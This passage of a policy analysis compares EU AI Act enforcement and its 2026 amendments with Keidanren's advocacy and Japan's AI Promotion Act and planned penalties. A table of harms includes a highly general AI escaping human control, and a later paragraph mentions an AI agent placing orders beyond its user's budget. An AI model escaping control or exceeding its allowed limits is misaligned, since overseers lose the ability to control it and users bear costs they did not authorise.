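The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or recall it, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that national authorities started enforcing other parts of the Act on the same day. Keidanren's 2021 reply does not cover general-purpose models because Parliament and the Council added that chapter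 later.

In its 2026 amendments, the EU took machinery out of the AI Act's own high-risk rules, and the Commission must put matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. This is close to the sector-by-sector approach that Keidanren proposed in 2020, but the rules will still be binding. People disagree about whether the amendments did much besides delay the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk AI and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, which seems too harsh, at least for machinery.

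Others think the change to the rules on machinery went too far. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to spot a worker and does not brake, leaving no record of what went wrong. They argue that technical standards cannot fill the gap until 2028, because a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

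The delay also has an effect beyond the new date, because a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could matter more than the postponement itself for products that stay on sale for many years.

### An example: AI that advises maintenance staff

One of Keidanren's examples in 2021 was AI that helps people maintain a safety component. The AI makes a diagnosis, and a human operator decides what to do. Keidanren argued that this made the AI less risky and that the EU should relax its classification rules accordingly. It did not name a product, but one example would be an AI system that reads vibration and temperature data from a lift's brakes and shows a technician which ones are wearing out.

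The 2021 draft set two conditions for AI in a product to be high-risk. The AI had to be a safety component or a regulated product itself, and the product had to need an outside safety assessment. Lifts can meet the second condition, but the first was harder to judge. Software on the maintenance firm's own computer was probably not a component of the lift. Software built into the lift might have been a safety component, because the definition included any component whose failure endangers people. Neither condition depended on the technician's role.

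Keidanren's argument depends on what the technician does when the AI reports nothing. If the technician still inspects every brake on schedule, a missed warning does little harm. But if the firm has cut back on inspections because it trusts the AI, the technician decides only about the faults the AI reports, and nobody will look at a worn brake that it misses.

The Act as passed in 2024 kept both conditions and made no exception for advice-only AI in products. The exemption for preparatory work applies only to systems on the list of sensitive uses. That list includes safety components in the public water supply, so a similar system that advises on the upkeep of a water company's pumps might be exempt from the high-risk rules, while the lift system could not be. It is hard to see a good safety reason for this difference.

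The 2026 amendments make the lift case clearer. AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as better performance or more efficient service, is not a safety component. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still is, even if it also serves other purposes. A supplier therefore could not avoid the rules just by selling the brake system as a way to reduce breakdowns. It would have to show that a missed warning would not endanger passengers, and regular human inspections would help show this. The amendments give Keidanren's argument some support, but they do not exempt every advisory system.

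If the system counts as high-risk, its provider will need risk management, technical documents, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment from August 2028. In December 2026 the provider needs none of these under the AI Act, although the EU's ordinary law on lifts applies.

Japan has no general category of high-risk AI, so the brake system's AI would not need to be classified. The law on lifts, including the regular inspections required by the Building Standards Act, would apply whether or not the maintenance firm used AI. The AI itself would be covered by the government's voluntary guidelines and the supplier's contract with the maintenance firm. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, argues that Japanese companies tend to follow such guidelines anyway, because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support and stricter rules. Even if that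 is true of most companies, nobody outside the firm would have to check the brake system's AI before it went into use.

### Why exporters want compatible rules

The AI Act can apply to a company in Japan if the output of its AI is used in the EU. Keidanren asked about this rule in 2021, and the adopted Act kept it. In April 2026 the EU-Japan Business Round Table was still asking the Commission for practical guidelines on the rule, with examples of what the Act does and does not cover.

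Softer rules in Japan are of limited use to a company that also sells in the EU. A lift maker will usually prefer one version of its software to two, so the stricter EU rules may also shape what it sells at home. It has to pay for the documents and tests the EU requires either way, while a rival that sells only in Japan can skip them. The exporter would benefit if customers and authorities in both places accepted the same documents and tests. Keidanren asked for part of this in 2021, when it proposed that companies outside the EU be able to get advance advice from the authorities and obtain public certification.

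The Round Table, which speaks for European as well as Japanese firms, has made similar requests. It wants the EU and Japan to avoid differences in their laws that slow innovation, and to work together on AI standards. It supported postponing the high-risk duties but asked the EU to set fixed dates and enact them before 2 August 2026, and the EU did both. It also wanted the EU to move AI in many regulated products from the Act's own rules to product law, but the EU did this only for machinery.

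The Japan Business Council in Europe, an organisation for Japanese companies operating there, is also separate from Keidanren. Keidanren used the council's charts of the draft Act in its October 2021 slides, but that does not mean Keidanren shares the council's views.

Yoshinaga thinks that binding global rules are unlikely and prefers gradual alignment through shared principles. She notes that Japan's guidelines for business already draw on the EU's Act. That should make it easier for a company to prepare for both, but following the Japanese guidelines has no legal effect in the EU. A company is presumed to comply with the Act only if it follows the EU's own harmonised standards, most of which are still unfinished.

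## How far has Japanese law followed Keidanren's position?

Japan has followed most of Keidanren's position so far, but the government is now preparing a bill that would penalise some providers of advanced AI. Keidanren's influence on the earlier policy is hard to judge, because most of the companies and business groups that advised the government wanted much the same thing.

### The economy ministry's 2021 report

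In *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), METI's Expert Group on How AI Principles Should Be Implemented compared guidelines with binding rules and concluded that binding horizontal rules were "unnecessary at the moment". It preferred a voluntary guideline that would help companies turn broad principles, such as fairness, into everyday procedures. It wanted the car and health care sectors to keep making their own rules.

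The group cited Keidanren's June 2020 comments to the EU twice, first as an example of industry support for a risk-based approach and then on trade secrets. On trade secrets, it quoted Keidanren alongside JEITA, the electronics industry's association, and agreed that authorities should encourage companies to explain their systems voluntarily instead of making them hand over source code. It also cited a warning in Keidanren's 2019 strategy that holding all AI users accountable in the same way, whatever the context, could discourage the use of AI.

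However, the group's main conclusion had a wider basis. It attributed its view of binding rules to "the opinions of industries" and to efforts to improve consumers' understanding of AI. Its main evidence of industry opinion was the public response to the European Commission's 2020 options paper. Many of the companies and industry groups that responded favoured soft law, and none favoured binding rules for all AI. These respondents were somewhat more open than Keidanren to rules on remote biometric identification.

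The expert group had no Keidanren representative, but its members included people from Panasonic, NTT Data and Microsoft Japan, and the heads of two consumer organisations.

The group recognised that companies might have too little reason to follow a voluntary guideline, so it suggested giving those that respected AI principles extra points when they bid for government contracts. Some companies worried instead that a voluntary checklist would become compulsory in practice. Both problems could easily arise, since a supplier has little choice if its biggest customer insists on the guideline, while a firm without such customers can ignore it.

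### The 2024 draft law and the study group

In February 2024 a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law for advanced AI models. The government would have designated certain developers and required them to test their models for safety and report to the state, with penalties for breaches. The draft was much closer to hard law than anything Keidanren had proposed for AI, and it shows that some in the party supported a stricter approach.

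The government then set up a study group on AI law, the AI制度研究会, which first met in August 2024. One of its fourteen members was Naganuma Miho of NEC, whom the official list also identifies as head of the international strategy working group in Keidanren's Committee on Digital Economy. Other members came from Fujitsu, NTT, two technology associations and a consumer organisation, and most of the rest were academics or lawyers.

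Companies at the hearing on 10 September mostly wanted to rely on existing law plus soft law, according to the minutes, *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). A lawyer from ABEJA, an AI company, argued that nobody can assess AI's risks apart from its uses, which is almost exactly what Keidanren had told the EU. Preferred Networks, which develops AI models and applies them in industry, argued that the market would weed out unethical AI because both developers and customers care about their reputations, and it wanted legislation only where the market failed to do so. It also doubted that foreign developers would give Japan security information even if the law required it.

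Some members of the study group were less sure. One accepted that reputation matters but said that important issues sometimes need hard law and enforcement of existing statutes. Another wanted more discussion of where to draw the line between hard and soft law.

Two days later, according to the minutes in *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), Google said that the government should improve existing law first and then fill any gaps. NTT wanted to start with soft law, collect cases of actual harm and ban particular practices in response. This approach could work for small, frequent harms such as misleading adverts, but it is a poor way to deal with a disaster that might happen only once.

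Big technology companies did not all oppose binding rules. Microsoft Japan went further than Keidanren and proposed requiring developers of very high-risk models to notify the government, and requiring a licence for the infrastructure these models run on. The infrastructure operators could then check that a developer had given notice.

One member said the study group had been hearing about responsible uses of AI and should also collect information about harm caused by irresponsible developers and users. This criticism is fair, because a careful company's experience is little evidence of how a careless one would respond to a guideline.

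### The interim report and the public's reply

The study group and its parent body, the AI戦略会議 (AI Strategy Council), published their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February. They recommended using law only where the government could not expect companies' voluntary efforts to deal with a problem. They also wanted ministries to apply existing sector laws before creating new ones. Both recommendations are very close to Keidanren's position.

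They also argued that Japanese companies generally take legal compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them more hesitant than necessary about research and new services. JEITA questioned this premise during the public consultation, noting that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan.

The report argued for more than leaving companies alone. It called for a statute to support government investigations and for rules that covered foreign companies too. It also said that writing a duty into law could influence companies even without a penalty.

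According to the officials' summary, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), the consultation on the draft drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. Many individuals wanted regulation with penalties, or a duty to disclose training data. Organisations were more concerned that government inquiries not be excessive and that definitions be clear. The totals do not measure public opinion, because people who answer a consultation are not a representative sample, and copyright and deepfakes drew especially many comments.

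Officials made some changes in response, such as adding that the government should consider asking developers to reduce inappropriate outputs and be suitably open about training data. But they told the study group that the substance was the same, and the final report kept its preference for voluntary measures.

### What the AI Promotion Act does

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. It took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's overview, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures under the Act, and they should try to use AI to become more efficient. The Act does not require them to register a system, test it before sale or obtain a certificate.

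After investigating an infringement of people's rights, the state can give the companies involved guidance and advice, but it cannot fine them under the Act for ignoring it. The Act also created an AI headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, which lets ministries coordinate but does not make any of them an AI regulator like those in the EU.

In December 2025 the government issued guidelines under the Act, asking organisations to match their precautions to the risk and to keep revising them as the technology changes, much as Keidanren and METI had recommended. The government's AI Basic Plan, also from December 2025, sets priorities for ministries, including wider use of AI and stronger domestic development. The government revised the plan in July 2026, but creating penalties for companies would require a statute.

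The government has continued to use soft law for other problems. It published non-binding draft rules that urge generative AI companies to disclose how they collect training data, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

### Existing laws that bind AI

A company that harms someone with AI can still break the law in Japan. In their interim report, the study group and its parent body mentioned criminal cases involving a virus written with generative AI, and a fraud in which someone used AI to create a female character and cheat people out of money. They also matched possible harms to existing statutes:

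| Possible harm | Main laws listed |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car malfunctions and injures someone | Vehicle safety, product liability and civil law |
| An employer uses AI to make unfair decisions about hiring or dismissal | Labour, privacy and disability discrimination law |
| Someone spreads AI-generated lies about an election candidate | Election law and criminal defamation law |
| Someone uses AI to write a computer virus | Criminal law and the law on unauthorised computer access |
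| A highly general AI escapes human control | None |

The table supports Keidanren's claim that existing law covers a lot, but these laws protect people only if someone enforces them. At a joint meeting in December 2024 (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2024), one member said that Japanese employers were using AI in recruitment without giving rejected applicants the explanation and right to object that international principles call for. The member added that some ministries seemed less active than others, and asked the Cabinet Office to lead checks on whether companies were obeying the law. This is a serious problem for a system built on sector laws, because an inactive ministry can leave a whole field unsupervised.

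### Low use and high anxiety

The study group and its parent body worried that Japan had fallen behind in using AI. They cited government figures showing that 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 34.6% in Germany. Among companies, 46.8% in Japan used it at work, compared with 84.7% in the United States. These figures come from a 2024 white paper and are now out of date, but they describe Japan before it had an AI law.

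A binding AI law therefore cannot have caused the gap. The figures are still consistent with Keidanren's argument about lost benefits, because such a law could have widened the gap. But they suggest that the main obstacle was something other than AI regulation.

Public distrust may have been part of the reason. In a KPMG survey that the report also cited, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share among the 17 countries surveyed. The share who thought AI needed regulation, 77%, was about average. Japanese respondents were therefore unusual mainly in their lack of confidence in the existing rules, which Keidanren wanted to rely on.

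In another survey, 620 people who were not keen to use generative AI said what would change their minds. Proper monitoring and auditing was among the most common answers, as were rules on privacy and data leaks, at about 22%. This somewhat supports the European Commission's argument that enforceable rules build trust, though people do not always act as they say they would in surveys.

### The move towards penalties

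The government's thinking changed in 2026 as AI-assisted cyberattacks increased. In October it was considering fines for companies that neglected to prevent such attacks or ignored official inquiries and orders, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), which cited the *Yomiuri* newspaper.

The Cabinet Office working group reviewing the Act proposed a more gradual system on 11 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Providers of the most capable AI would have to take safety measures and report to the state, which could then make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties. The outline of 18 November covered foreign providers and limited the penalties to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, 日本時事新聞 reported. A company with poor safety measures would therefore have a chance to correct them before it faced a penalty.

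On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend the Act, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government still has to submit the bill to parliament, as it plans to do, so the duties it would impose are not yet law.

The bill would end Japan's reliance on purely voluntary cooperation for the most capable AI. It still fits the test in the 2025 interim report fairly well, because the working group found that some businesses had not cooperated voluntarily. Keidanren had also allowed for new rules on serious risks.

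### How much influence did Keidanren have?

The clearest evidence of Keidanren's influence is in METI's 2021 report, in which the expert group cited Keidanren and adopted a similar position on trade secrets. Keidanren, which had been making much the same case for years, later had a seat on the study group that shaped the AI Promotion Act.

However, the study group's minutes do not name the speakers. In December 2024 one member supported starting from existing law and soft law, praised the draft report for taking business into account, and asked the government to listen to the business world. In February 2025 a member supported the final report on behalf of the business community, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). Either speaker could have been Naganuma, but other members also came from companies or industry associations. Even if the minutes named the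 speakers, they would not show whether the comments changed anyone's mind.

Keidanren was not among the 38 organisations that commented in the consultation. It may have felt no need to comment, since it already had a seat. NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and JEITA all commented, as did the Japan Association of New Economy, a separate business group, which wanted soft law with minimal hard law and warned that penalties could discourage innovation. So many organisations made similar arguments that the government might well have reached the same result without Keidanren.

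AI policy was also changing abroad. On 20 January 2025, the United States revoked its 2023 order on AI safety, which had been one model for requiring developers of advanced AI to report to the state. The revocation cannot explain the study group's light approach, because the group had published its draft in December 2024, but the US election that November may have affected expectations.

Keidanren probably helped make soft law the normal starting point for Japanese officials, especially in 2021. There is much less reason to think it decided the content of the 2025 Act. The planned penalties suggest that Keidanren's influence is limited when the government sees a security threat.

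### When a sector law is the obstacle

In January 2026 Keidanren asked a government working group to ease the limits on AI legal services. The main limit is Article 72 of the Attorney Act, which bars non-lawyers from handling legal cases for payment. Breaking it is a crime. The Ministry of Justice published guidance in 2023 on when AI contract-checking services are lawful, but a company that sells advice about an actual dispute takes a much greater risk.

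The Attorney Act complicates Keidanren's preference for sector rules, because it is a long-standing law for one field and restricts AI more severely than the AI Promotion Act does. Other industries have raised similar problems. Yamato Transport told the study group in 2024 that it could not freely use AI in some of its transport business and that the industry's laws needed rebuilding. JEITA asked for guidance on what happens when AI does work that a sector law assumes a person will do.

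The request is consistent with Keidanren's position, since Keidanren can want sector laws to govern AI and still want to change a bad one. But it suggests that Keidanren cares more about limiting restrictions than about which kind of law imposes them. Clients also need some protection. A tenant who misses a court deadline because of bad advice may lose their home, whether the advice came from software or an unqualified person. Easing Article 72 would be easier to defend if providers had to meet some standard of accuracy and compensate clients for serious mistakes.

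In June 2026, members of the government's regulatory reform council wanted the government to remove rules that hold AI back, but also to create or strengthen others according to risk. That seems better than treating deregulation as the goal, because a rule written for human professionals may be too strict about routine contracts and contain no useful requirements for an AI system.

An expert panel began examining on 24 November how far AI may do work reserved for licensed professionals, 日本時事新聞 reported. It is also considering who should be responsible when an AI agent makes a contract, such as an order that exceeds its user's budget. The panel plans to settle its basic approach by the end of 2026. The regulatory reform council is separately discussing rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to finalise its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan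 Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.
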